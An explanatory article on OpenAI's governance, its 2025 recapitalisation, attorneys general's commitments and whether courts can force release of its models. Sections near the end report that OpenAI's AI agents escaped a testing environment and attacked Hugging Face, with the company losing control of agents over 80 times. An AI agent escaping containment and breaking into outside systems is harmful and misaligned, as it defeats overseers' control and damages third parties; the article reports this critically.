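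Most of the staff moved as well. This probably mattered more than the transfer of existing technology, because employment contracts in the industry usually give an employer the rights to what its staff invent. GPT-3 and ChatGPT both came after the move. If the company's contracts followed this pattern, these models never belonged to the nonprofit, which could transfer only earlier work, such as GPT-1.

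The price matters because a charity may sell its property for a fair price, and must then use the proceeds for its charitable purpose. If the valuation was fair, the nonprofit exchanged its early technology for a financial stake, and its charitable obligations now apply to that stake. If the valuation was too low, the nonprofit gave investors a private benefit at its own expense. The natural remedy would be to give the nonprofit more money or a larger stake, which would not make the technology public.

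To claim the technology itself, a critic would have to argue that the nonprofit held it in a charitable trust for open release. Under general trust law, a buyer who knows that a sale breaches a trust can take the property subject to that trust. The company could hardly have claimed not to know this, because the nonprofit's board controlled both sides of the transaction. But the critic would first have to prove that the qualified promise in the 2015 certificate created such a trust. Even then, the claim would most naturally cover technology from 2019 or earlier, which has little commercial value today.

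### Microsoft's licence

Microsoft has had rights to OpenAI's technology that the public lacks. In July 2019 it announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for commercialising any technology short of AGI (Fortune, 2019). Brockman told Fortune that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology", and that it would refuse any licence that conflicted with its mission.

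OpenAI made an exception for AGI. Not For Private Gain describes the company's commitment that AGI, once developed, would belong exclusively to the nonprofit for the benefit of humanity. The critics warned that this commitment would not automatically survive the change to a PBC. AGI was the clearest case in which the nonprofit itself would have owned a model, although it would still have had to decide whether to publish it.

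Under terms Microsoft (2026) announced in April 2026, its licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030. These payments are subject to a total cap and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026) took that phrase to mean that the special treatment of AGI had ended, although the two companies had said in February that their definition of AGI was unchanged.

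An exclusive licence can prevent a developer from releasing a model, because the developer may have promised not to give anyone else the same rights. Microsoft's exclusive licence cannot have ruled out every release, since OpenAI published open-weight models in August 2025, before the terms changed. The new terms remove a possible contractual obstacle to release, but they give nobody outside the two companies a right to the weights.

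### How the profit cap worked

The cap limited how much profit each investor could receive, and any excess went to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, OpenAI set the cap at 100 times the amount invested. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that person's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion.

According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each later investor, although people often assume that the 100-fold cap applied to everyone. The post adds that Altman said in 2021 that the cap had fallen to a single-digit multiple. Under a sixfold cap, for example, a $10 million investment could return at most $60 million. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the cap would rise over time, which would have reduced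 the nonprofit's share of very large profits.

The cap applied only to money. The public might have benefited from how the nonprofit used its share, but exceeding the cap would not have given anyone a right to use or copy a model.

### The Foundation's shares since 2025

OpenAI wanted to replace the cap with ordinary shares because, according to its letter, many potential investors had refused to invest under the old structure and others had invested on condition that the structure change soon. In the October 2025 recapitalisation, the nonprofit exchanged its interests for 26 per cent of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

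A simplified example shows what the nonprofit gained and lost. Suppose a company has one outside investor, who put in $10 million and receives all the profits up to a cap of 100 times that amount. The table compares the nonprofit's income under that arrangement with its income from a fixed shareholding of 26 per cent or, after dilution, 22.5 per cent.

| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's income under the cap | With 26 per cent | With 22.5 per cent |
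|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | Nothing | $130 million | $112.5 million |
| $1 billion | Nothing | $260 million | $225 million |
| $2 billion | $1 billion | $520 million | $450 million |
| $10 billion | $9 billion | $2.6 billion | $2.25 billion |

The 26 per cent shareholding is better for the nonprofit until total profits reach about $1.35 billion, and the cap is better above that. OpenAI's real arrangements were more complicated, with many investors, different caps and a capped stake for the nonprofit itself. But there too, the nonprofit gets more from shares if the company does moderately well and more from the cap if profits are enormous. Whether the exchange was fair therefore depends on how likely enormous profits were.

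*Not For Private Gain* argued that abandoning the caps and the commitment on AGI could transfer extraordinary wealth and power from the public to investors. OpenAI partly compensated the Foundation with a warrant, a contractual right to significant additional equity if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

The Foundation's percentage stake has fallen since the closing. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. The new investors were therefore buying about 14 per cent of the company, which would reduce a 26 per cent stake to about 22.3 per cent, close to the 22.5 per cent in later ownership figures. The same calculation gives Microsoft about 23 per cent, but *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026) puts its stake at about 27 per cent, based on a filing for the quarter that ended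 on the day of the announcement. The filing may not count all the new shares, since OpenAI described the $122 billion as committed capital.

The Foundation's stake can be worth more even if its percentage is smaller. In early 2026 OpenAI valued the stake at more than $180 billion. News reports in December 2026 gave a figure of $167 billion because they relied on a tax filing that covers only the period up to 31 December 2025. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times, breaks that total down into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to shares. The Foundation had started 2025 with about $14 million.

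The $167 billion is the value of the Foundation's shares, not of technology it owns. The shares are valuable because the company owns or controls valuable technology, but a shareholder does not own a company's property and cannot publish its code. The Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, and it could sell shares and give away the money, but it could not give away a model in the same way.

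### When a company's work counts as the nonprofit's own

Tax law sometimes treats a company's activities as those of a nonprofit that owns part of it. This attribution depends mainly on whether the company is taxed as a partnership or a corporation. An LLC with several owners is taxed as a partnership unless it chooses to be taxed as a corporation.

The IRS explained the partnership rule in Revenue Ruling 98-15 (1998), which concerned two nonprofits that had each put a hospital into an LLC owned jointly with a for-profit company. The IRS treated the LLC's activities as the nonprofit's own and asked whether they still served a charitable purpose. One nonprofit kept its exemption because it appointed three of the LLC's five directors and because the LLC's governing documents required the directors to put the community's health ahead of profit. The other lost its exemption because it appointed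 only half the directors, its LLC's documents contained no such requirement, and an affiliate of its for-profit partner managed the hospital.

In Revenue Ruling 2004-51 (2004), a university and a company each owned half of an LLC that ran training seminars for teachers by video. The IRS again attributed the LLC's activities to the university, but let it keep its exemption. The seminars were an insubstantial part of what the university did, and the university controlled their content.

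Tax law generally treats a corporation as separate from its shareholders, even if one of them controls it. The IRS can disregard that separation if the corporation has no real business of its own, or if its parent runs its daily affairs so closely that the corporation is merely an arm of the parent. Owning the shares and choosing the directors is not normally enough.

### How the recapitalisation affects the public-availability rule

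Before October 2025, OpenAI resembled the hospitals more than the university, because the capped-profit company did nearly all its work. If that company was a partnership for tax purposes, its research and sales counted as the nonprofit's own. The LLC could have chosen to be taxed as a corporation instead. Readers can check this in Schedule R of Form 990, which lists related partnerships and corporations separately. The nonprofit controlled the company and the operating agreement put the mission first, which were the features that let the first hospital keep its exemption.

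Those features protect an exemption only if the company follows them in practice. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, the nonprofit-law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz warned that the for-profit entities might put making money ahead of the charitable purpose if OpenAI did not meet its state and federal obligations. They argued that some government authority must stay alert to this risk.

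OpenAI denied violating the terms of its exemption. It argued in its letter that paying employees and rewarding investors helped it pursue its mission, and that charities commonly work through for-profit companies. It gave the example of the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the company that develops Firefox. The example supports the point that a charity may control a business, but the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its company, so it has no outside investors to satisfy, and Firefox is open source.

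Critics' best argument under the public-availability rule relied on attributing the company's research to the nonprofit. If the research was the nonprofit's, then an organisation that had called itself scientific was keeping its most valuable models secret. OpenAI had possible defences, and even if they had failed, the nonprofit would have lost only its tax exemption and the company would have kept the model weights.

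The recapitalisation weakened this argument considerably. OpenAI Group is a corporation, so its research generally no longer counts as the Foundation's. The Foundation itself mainly makes grants and oversees the company, and neither activity produces models.

The rule applies only to the results of an organisation's own research. A critic could still argue that it extends to what an organisation controls indirectly, and that the Foundation controls the company's technology by choosing the company's directors. But it is difficult to treat a model that the company began developing after October 2025 as a result of the Foundation's own research.

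Models from 2019 to 2025 are a harder case. If the company was a partnership when it trained GPT-4, tax law may have treated the work as the nonprofit's research. The Foundation still indirectly controls the results. OpenAI could answer that attributing a partnership's work to a nonprofit helps the IRS judge the organisation's activities in a given year, but does not permanently classify an invention as the nonprofit's. Revenue Rulings 98-15 and 2004-51 do not address the question, since neither concerned research.

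### Who appoints the directors, and whom they serve

The Foundation does not own the models, but it chooses the OpenAI Group directors who decide what happens to them. Its special voting rights let it appoint all of the directors and replace them at any time, whatever percentage of the shares it holds. OpenAI told California's attorney general that the nonprofit would also have to consent to significant decisions, including a sale of the company or a change to its mission.

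The directors' duties have changed, however. The operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. As directors of a Delaware PBC, they must now by default balance the stated public benefit, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI writes in *Our structure* that a PBC "is required to advance its stated mission", which is true only as part of that balance.

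*Not For Private Gain* argued that the power to dismiss directors would not make up for the weaker duty. Suppose the Foundation wants the company to publish a model's weights and the directors refuse because shareholders would lose too much. The Foundation can replace them, but the new directors would have the same duty to consider shareholders and may reach the same conclusion. *Not For Private Gain* therefore asked regulators to require OpenAI to write the mission's priority into the PBC's certificate. The attorneys general later obtained several commitments on safety and control.

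This objection is strongest where publication would cost shareholders a great deal and the public benefit is uncertain. It matters less in other cases because Delaware law gives a PBC's directors wide discretion if they are informed and have no personal interest in the decision. Directors would probably be protected whether they published an older model to help researchers or refused to. The balancing duty rarely requires a particular decision, so it is a poor basis for an order to release a model.

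State oversight has also become less direct. An attorney general can act against a charity's directors, and until 2025 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit managed the business through OpenAI GP LLC. The critics pointed out that an attorney general has no equivalent authority over a PBC's directors who put profit first. Only significant shareholders can enforce the directors' duty to balance profit with other interests, and the critics knew of no reported case of a shareholder doing so. The Foundation is one of those shareholders, and an attorney general can ask whether the Foundation's directors are using their powers properly.

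Most of those directors also sit on the board of the company, OpenAI Group. At the closing, the only exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's meetings without a vote. OpenAI planned to have a second director serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. It defended the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance, and the overlap does give the Foundation good information about the company. But Chan Loui and Horwitz had argued that the nonprofit needed independence from OpenAI. Directors who have approved the company's decision to keep a model secret are unlikely to challenge it when they meet as the Foundation's board.

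Other nonprofits share this problem. The law professors Eldar and Orberg, who compare American and European rules, write that US law strictly limits private foundations but lets other nonprofits control businesses with few safeguards against outside investors' influence. The OpenAI Foundation benefits from these looser rules because it is still a public charity.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

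In November 2023 the nonprofit's board tested its control of the company by removing Altman as chief executive and as a director, and removing Brockman from the board. It did not need investors' permission, and Microsoft, which had committed billions of dollars, had no seat on the board. Altman returned as chief executive within five days.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it depended on staff who were free to leave. Nearly all of them supported him, and most threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs and already had a licence to OpenAI's technology. If they had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with models but few people to improve them. In a law review article on the governance of AI companies, Fan and Nguyen trace the crisis to friction within OpenAI's structure, which combined a nonprofit and a for-profit out of concern for safety.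 They propose that the law require AI start-ups to have a safety committee at board level.

The coalition that petitioned California's attorney general attributed the staff's support for Altman to their financial stakes in the company. OpenAI called that claim outrageous and said there was no evidence for it. Employees could have been motivated both by their valuable shares of the company's profits and by belief in its mission.

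Benjamin Leff examined in ProMarket whether Microsoft's involvement in the changes to OpenAI's board had violated nonprofit law, an issue that Musk's lawsuit had raised. Microsoft later received a nonvoting observer's seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024. According to OpenAI, the observer missed any part of a meeting that could create a conflict of interest, and Microsoft never controlled the company. OpenAI also said that the crisis had led to stronger governance, including five new independent directors and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy.

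A board that ordered the release of OpenAI's best model would face similar pressure, because employees and investors would stand to lose money. The board might give way even if it had the legal right to insist, as it did over Altman. The Foundation's power to replace the company's directors has the same practical limit.

### The planned share offering

OpenAI did not go public in 2026, so no offering has changed who owns the technology or controls the company. In June it announced that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering but had not decided on the timing (Fortune, 2026). By December it expected to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

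OpenAI has been trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had secured about $11 billion by early December, according to Faisal's (2026) summary of a Financial Times report. Selling the full amount would reduce a 22.5 per cent stake to about 22.1 per cent. The Foundation would lose a little of its claim on future profits but keep its full power to appoint directors, which does not depend on the size of its stake.

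A public offering could make the directors' duties easier to enforce. Shareholders in an unlisted Delaware PBC need at least 2 per cent of the shares to sue over the duty to balance, or about $25 billion of stock at OpenAI's target valuation. Once a PBC is listed, $2 million of stock is enough. Some investors might want more openness, but others could sue because a release had cost them money.

An offering would also require OpenAI to publish a prospectus, which would have to describe the Foundation's voting rights and the company's important contracts. The prospectus would probably be better evidence of who owns the models than the nonprofit's tax returns, which never had to identify the owner.

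## What state attorneys general required of OpenAI

If a charity has a duty to release its technology, a state attorney general is usually the official best placed to enforce it in court. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, reviewed OpenAI's recapitalisation and agreed in October 2025 not to object, in return for about twenty commitments on control, safety and oversight. None of the commitments requires OpenAI to publish code, model weights or research.

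### Why attorneys general enforce charitable purposes

The named beneficiaries of a private trust can sue if the trustee misuses the property. A charity instead serves a large and indefinite public, so the law gives a state official the job of protecting its purpose. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

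The memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) summarises the attorney general's powers under the state's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. The attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, protecting charitable assets and ensuring that charities comply with their articles of incorporation. The act also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI's nonprofit has its headquarters in San Francisco, so it answers to California as well as Delaware. Critics made the same point in the *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, citing a 2012 California decision, *Lidow v. Superior Court*.

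A state attorney general can sue to enforce a charity's duties, while the IRS cannot tell a charity what to do with its property. If the founder of a charitable laboratory bought its best model for a tenth of its value, the IRS could tax the founder, but an attorney general could sue to recover the model, or the rest of its value, for the laboratory. If the laboratory's certificate of incorporation required it to publish every model it trained, the attorney general could also ask a court to enforce that requirement. But an attorney general can enforce only duties that a charity already has, so he or she cannot require it to publish merely because publishing would be good for the public.

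Attorneys general also choose which cases to bring. When Musk named Bonta as a party in his lawsuit over OpenAI, Bonta asked the federal court to dismiss him, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). He relied partly on the Eleventh Amendment, which limits lawsuits against states in federal court.

### The mission and the Charter

OpenAI and Bonta's office signed the California memorandum on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced her Statement of No Objection the next day. Not For Private Gain (2026) compared the two texts paragraph by paragraph and found nearly all the same commitments in both. Only California obtained a promise that OpenAI would keep its headquarters in the state.

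The first group of commitments concerns OpenAI's purpose. The PBC must have the same mission as the nonprofit, and the nonprofit had to keep the mission that was in its certificate at the time of the recapitalisation in October 2025. This preserves anything the certificate then contained about sharing technology, but it does not restore the 2015 promise to seek to open source technology.

Jennings's office described the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. The word "distribution" does not require free release, either here or in the 2015 certificate.

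The PBC must also publish the OpenAI Charter, in which OpenAI predicts that it will publish less of its research. The only other document that the memorandum requires OpenAI to make public is a yearly report on the mission.

### Safety decisions and the power to halt a release

A PBC's directors must usually balance several interests, but the memorandum requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain considers this the most important concession the attorneys general obtained.

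The rule could affect decisions about open weights because it removes a commercial reason for secrecy while leaving the safety reason in place. If a model would help researchers but might also help criminals write malware, the directors may weigh that risk against the benefit when deciding whether to publish it. They may not consider the revenue the company would lose once anyone could run the model for free.

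OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain points out, so it is unclear how many decisions the rule covers. Keeping a harmless older model private might not count as a safety issue, in which case the directors could consider profit.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can require precautions, up to halting the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others.

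The memorandum does not give the committee a matching power to order a release. The committee's express powers are to review, to require precautions and to stop a release. If it concluded that publishing a model's weights would make the world safer, it could recommend publication. To compel publication, the Foundation would have to rely on its ordinary power to replace the company's directors.

### The nonprofit's access to research

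The commitment closest to a duty to share technology requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation, rather than the public, the services and resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. These can include staff, advanced research, intellectual property and AI models. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. OpenAI Group cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent.

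Any arrangement giving the Foundation access to advanced research and intellectual property must be "designed to preserve the value of the intellectual property". The announcement from Jennings's office described this access but did not mention the condition.

The Foundation might, for example, want to help clinics in poor countries diagnose disease. It could ask the company to run a model for them at no charge, which would keep the weights secret and preserve most of their commercial value. It would have much more trouble demanding the weights of OpenAI's best model to post online, because competitors could then offer the same model without paying for its development. An old model the company no longer sells would be a better candidate for release, since publishing it might cost the company very little.

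The Foundation has the final say over which services and resources it reasonably requires, but this probably does not override the separate condition on intellectual property. A critic could still rely on the final say, and that argument has some force because the memorandum does not forbid the Foundation to share what it receives.

### Reports, meetings and notice

OpenAI Group must publish a "fully public" report at least once a year that demonstrates its progress toward the mission. The memorandum does not require the report to include any technical content. OpenAI could probably comply by describing its safety work, its products and their effects, without explaining how it trained a model.

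The attorney general receives more information than the public does. Members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior members of the company must be available every quarter. OpenAI must also give the office timely information about its operations. Bonta could use these meetings to ask why OpenAI had kept a particular model closed, but the memorandum does not require OpenAI to change its decision.

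The nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four changes:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- an amendment that removes the nonprofit's sole right to appoint the company's directors, or materially reduces the rights of its special shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The attorney general can hire experts to review these changes at the nonprofit's expense. The notice period gives the attorney general time to go to court, but no veto. Neither releasing nor withholding a model requires notice. The company needs the nonprofit's approval to sell material assets, but it could sell technology without notice to the attorney general if the sale did not change who controlled the company.

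### Why there is no term on release

The attorneys general may have left out a release requirement because they saw no duty for OpenAI to release its technology, or because they had other priorities. The length of their reviews supports the first explanation. Bonta's office investigated for a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Jennings's office took more than a year and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. Both attorneys general also agreed to protect the technology's commercial value, which they probably would not have done if they believed OpenAI had to make it public.

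The attorneys general also addressed more than the price and structure of the transaction. During the review, they wrote jointly to OpenAI about reports of how its products interacted with children, according to The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. The memorandum includes a commitment to reduce risks to teenagers. The attorneys general could have raised openness in the same way.

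However, Bonta did not rule on everything the charity owes when he decided not to object to the transaction. He "expressly reserves all rights and waives none" in the memorandum. The memorandum also requires the nonprofit's board to carry out its charitable purpose in accordance with its certificate. If the certificate did create a duty to release technology, the memorandum would reinforce that duty.

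It is also possible that nobody sought a requirement to publish research or weights. Jennings had three aims, according to her office: to put the safety mission ahead of profit, to keep the nonprofit in control, and to have the nonprofit treated fairly in money and access to technology. OpenAI's critics had similar priorities. In its May 2025 letter to both attorneys general, Not For Private Gain listed six safeguards that the restructuring put at risk, and none of them concerned publishing research or weights.

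Given the critics' priorities, bargaining is enough to explain most of the silence, since officials rarely negotiate for something neither side has asked for. The condition on intellectual property is stronger evidence. It suggests that both attorneys general, or at least Bonta, thought keeping valuable technology private was compatible with OpenAI's mission, but it does not establish that either of them examined a claimed duty to publish and rejected it.

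The California memorandum contains all the terms of the agreement and excludes any other understanding, so no one can argue that OpenAI also made an unwritten promise of openness as part of it. The only parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit, and the San Francisco Superior Court resolves their disputes. Even if the memorandum had mentioned model weights, a member of the public who wanted them would have no obvious claim under it.

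### OpenAI's record since the agreements

Bonta said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritised safety. Jennings welcomed a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". Not For Private Gain called the restructuring a major loss for the public, but acknowledged that the nonprofit had kept a critical responsibility for safety.

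The table summarises what is known about OpenAI's performance. Most of it comes from Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which other critics published a year after the agreement, is the source for the appointment of a second independent director.

| Commitment | What is known |
|---|---|
| Same mission for the company and the nonprofit | No announced change |
| Publish the Charter | Still on OpenAI's website |
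| Committee can halt releases | Two formal requests for delay |
| Resources for the nonprofit | The contract is secret, and there is no public sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
| A second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, within a year | Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September 2026 |
| Meetings with the attorney general | No public information |
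| 21 days' notice of key changes | No known event that required it |

The yearly report is the commitment most directly related to openness. OpenAI had not published one by early September 2026, and no news coverage of one seems to have appeared by early December. Not For Private Gain expected the report around late October, a year after the restructuring. The memorandum requires a report "at least annually" but sets no exact date. OpenAI might argue that it still has time, but the requirement would mean little if the first report could come long after the first year.

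The requirement to publish the report is a full legal duty, because an identifiable official can ask a named court to enforce it. Bonta could seek a court order for the report far more easily than one for a model's weights. But the report might contain nothing that would help an outsider build or run a model. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to cover eight topics in it, including the safety committee's decisions and resources, directors' conflicts of interest and the effects of a public offering, but technical research was not among them.

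The critics' evidence on other commitments is mixed. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. It relied mainly on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in June but advised that they did not need to stop it. This is good evidence of poor safety decisions but weaker evidence that directors put profit first, since carelessness or misjudgement can also lead to such mistakes.

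The memorandum protects the mission stated in the nonprofit's certificate. The *OpenAI Report Card* accused OpenAI of removing safety from its mission during the restructuring, but that change was to the mission statement in OpenAI's tax return. The *Report Card*'s argument about the boards is stronger, because even after Christiano's appointment, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also served on the company's board.

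### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026 in the San Francisco Superior Court, which also resolves disputes under the memorandum. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute but does not cite the act on supervising charities. The opening paragraphs do not mention the memorandum.

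Bonta alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled people about how carefully it ran those tests. According to the complaint, hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Some of these allegations could have supported a claim under the memorandum. Bonta accuses OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which resembles a breach of the rule that safety decisions consider only the mission. He also accuses it of answering his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents, although it had agreed to give his office timely information about its operations. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the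 Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a Politico report, had linked his investigation to the safety commitments in the memorandum.

Consumer and nuisance law have practical advantages over the memorandum, which sets no penalties. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bonta is seeking an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation under those laws. They also apply directly to the company, whereas an attorney general's authority over charities mainly covers the Foundation and its directors. Florida's attorney general similarly sued the Foundation and the company under consumer and common law in June 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026).

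OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. The company said it had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

A victory for California would probably not make OpenAI's models more open. Bonta wants better safeguards and monitoring, and a court order requiring these could delay releases. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, fifteen states demanded transparency from OpenAI after the break-in. They too were responding to a security failure, not to the secrecy of OpenAI's weights.

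An attorney general could use the same consumer law if OpenAI misled the public about its openness, for example by advertising a model as open source while withholding its weights. The law also applies to ordinary companies, so the case would not depend on OpenAI's charitable origins. The most natural remedy would be to make OpenAI stop or correct the false claim, which it could do without releasing the model.

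## Whether a donor or the public can enforce openness in court

Since neither Bonta nor Jennings required OpenAI to release anything, anyone who wants a court to order a release must sue privately. A donor can sometimes do this if the gift was for a specific purpose, but an ordinary member of the public almost never can. The leading case is *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk claimed that he gave OpenAI about $38 million on the condition that it be open source and stay a nonprofit. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, and the jury did not decide whether either condition existed.

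### Who may sue a charity

A plaintiff needs standing, meaning a stake in the dispute that the law recognises. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* reproduces a January 2026 ruling in which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers traced how California widened who has standing to enforce a charitable trust. Until 1964 only the state's attorney general could do so. That year the California Supreme Court decided in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* that anyone with a "sufficient special interest" in the trust, such as a trustee, could also sue. The court saw practical problems in relying on the attorney general alone, but it also wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation" by the general public.

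A researcher who wants to study the weights of GPT-4 therefore does not have standing merely because OpenAI exists to benefit humanity. Billions of other people have the same interest. If that interest gave them standing, some could sue to make OpenAI publish a model and others to keep it secret. The researcher can ask the attorney general to act, or ask for permission to sue as a "relator", a private person who brings a case with the attorney general's authority. The attorney general can refuse both requests.

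The law has treated donors less consistently. The second edition of the Restatement of Trusts (1959), an influential summary of American trust law, ruled out suits by the settlor (the person who creates a trust), but the third edition (2012) allows them. In *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a California appeals court let a donor sue. The donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery to support basic research, and complained that the university had not appointed a qualified person. The court held that the attorney general's power to enforce the gift did not take away the donor's own right to enforce it.

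A court in a state that still follows the second edition could dismiss the same donor's suit, so the outcome can depend as much on where the charity operates as on what the donor wrote. OpenAI argued that California's statute on such suits did not apply to it because it is a Delaware corporation. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California and mainly worked there.

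### When a gift creates a charitable trust

A donor with standing must still prove that there is a trust to enforce. Under California law, a charitable trust requires an intention to create it, property for it to cover, and a charitable purpose.

**Intention** means that the donor set out to bind the recipient. A donor who writes "I hope you will share your work" has expressed a wish, which the laboratory is free to ignore. The donor need not use the word "trust", but has to make clear that the laboratory must use the money in a certain way.

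**Property** is usually the gift itself and whatever the recipient buys with it. A gift is harder to trace to a model than to a building, because a laboratory may train the model with money from many donors and investors, using methods its staff developed years earlier.

Most claims about openness are likely to fail because the gift's **purpose** is too general. Under the Restatement's third edition, an outright gift to a charity for its general purposes does not create a trust, while a gift to a hospital "to support medical research" does. Suppose a donor gives a laboratory $1 million for whatever it needs. The laboratory must spend the money on its charitable mission, but the donor has not created a separate trust. If the donor instead gives the money to build and publish a model that diagnoses malaria, the purpose is specific enough to create one.

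A gift's stated purpose can be specific enough to create a trust but too vague to support a court order to release technology. A gift "for open AI research" might bind a laboratory to do open research, but a judge could not tell from those words whether the laboratory had to publish a paper, its code or its model weights.

### The evidence for Musk's two terms

Musk gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and paid $12.7 million towards OpenAI's office rent from September 2016 to September 2020. No gift document set out terms, according to Courthouse News, so he had to rely on emails, the founding documents and his own testimony to prove them. OpenAI's lawyers argued at trial that the gifts were unconditional, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

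Musk had better evidence that OpenAI had promised to stay a nonprofit. In September 2017 he emailed his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, and that otherwise he would be a fool giving them free money for a start-up. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman gave a similar assurance, but in November he wrote in his private files that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit. He wrote that if they became a "b-corp" (a kind of for-profit company) three months later, "then it was a lie".

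The timing of these messages weakens them as evidence of a trust. OpenAI pointed out that Musk had already given most of the money by then, and a promise made after a gift does not easily become a term of it. Musk had also proposed that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, his car company, "as its cash cow", which is hard to reconcile with an absolute condition against commercial ties.

The evidence for an open-source term was weaker. In its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI promised to seek to open source technology, but only "when applicable". Musk testified that he had attached the term, and that he agreed to keep funding OpenAI once he understood that its mission as "a nonprofit open-source company" would continue. The assurances from Altman and Brockman that Gonzalez Rogers quoted are all about the nonprofit structure, and none mentions publishing code.

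An email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave Musk some support. In March 2018 Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded "an open effort" so that OpenAI could build something closed and for-profit on top of it. The email shows how a well-informed observer understood the donations, but Scott had no part in arranging them.

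Other documents supported OpenAI. According to the January 2026 ruling on FindLaw, the founders had agreed that the foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", which describes a charity that keeps what it develops. In a 2016 email, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as AI advanced. OpenAI's application for tax exemption disclosed no agreement with Musk.

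If an open-source term existed, there is good evidence that OpenAI broke it. In July 2019 the nonprofit and its new capped-profit company both signed an agreement giving Microsoft the exclusive right to commercialise one of their models for a year, so the model could not be open source during that year. The nonprofit had therefore promised a business partner to keep a model closed, which goes further than deciding for itself that a release would be unwise.

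### The March 2025 order

Musk asked the court in late 2024 to stop OpenAI's planned conversion while the case continued. To get such an order, called a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff generally has to show that he is likely to win. Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 because "the threshold question of whether a charitable trust was created remains a toss-up" (quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). She rejected OpenAI's claim that there was "no evidence" of commitments to Musk, according to Courthouse News, but found that the emails did not meet the high burden for an injunction.

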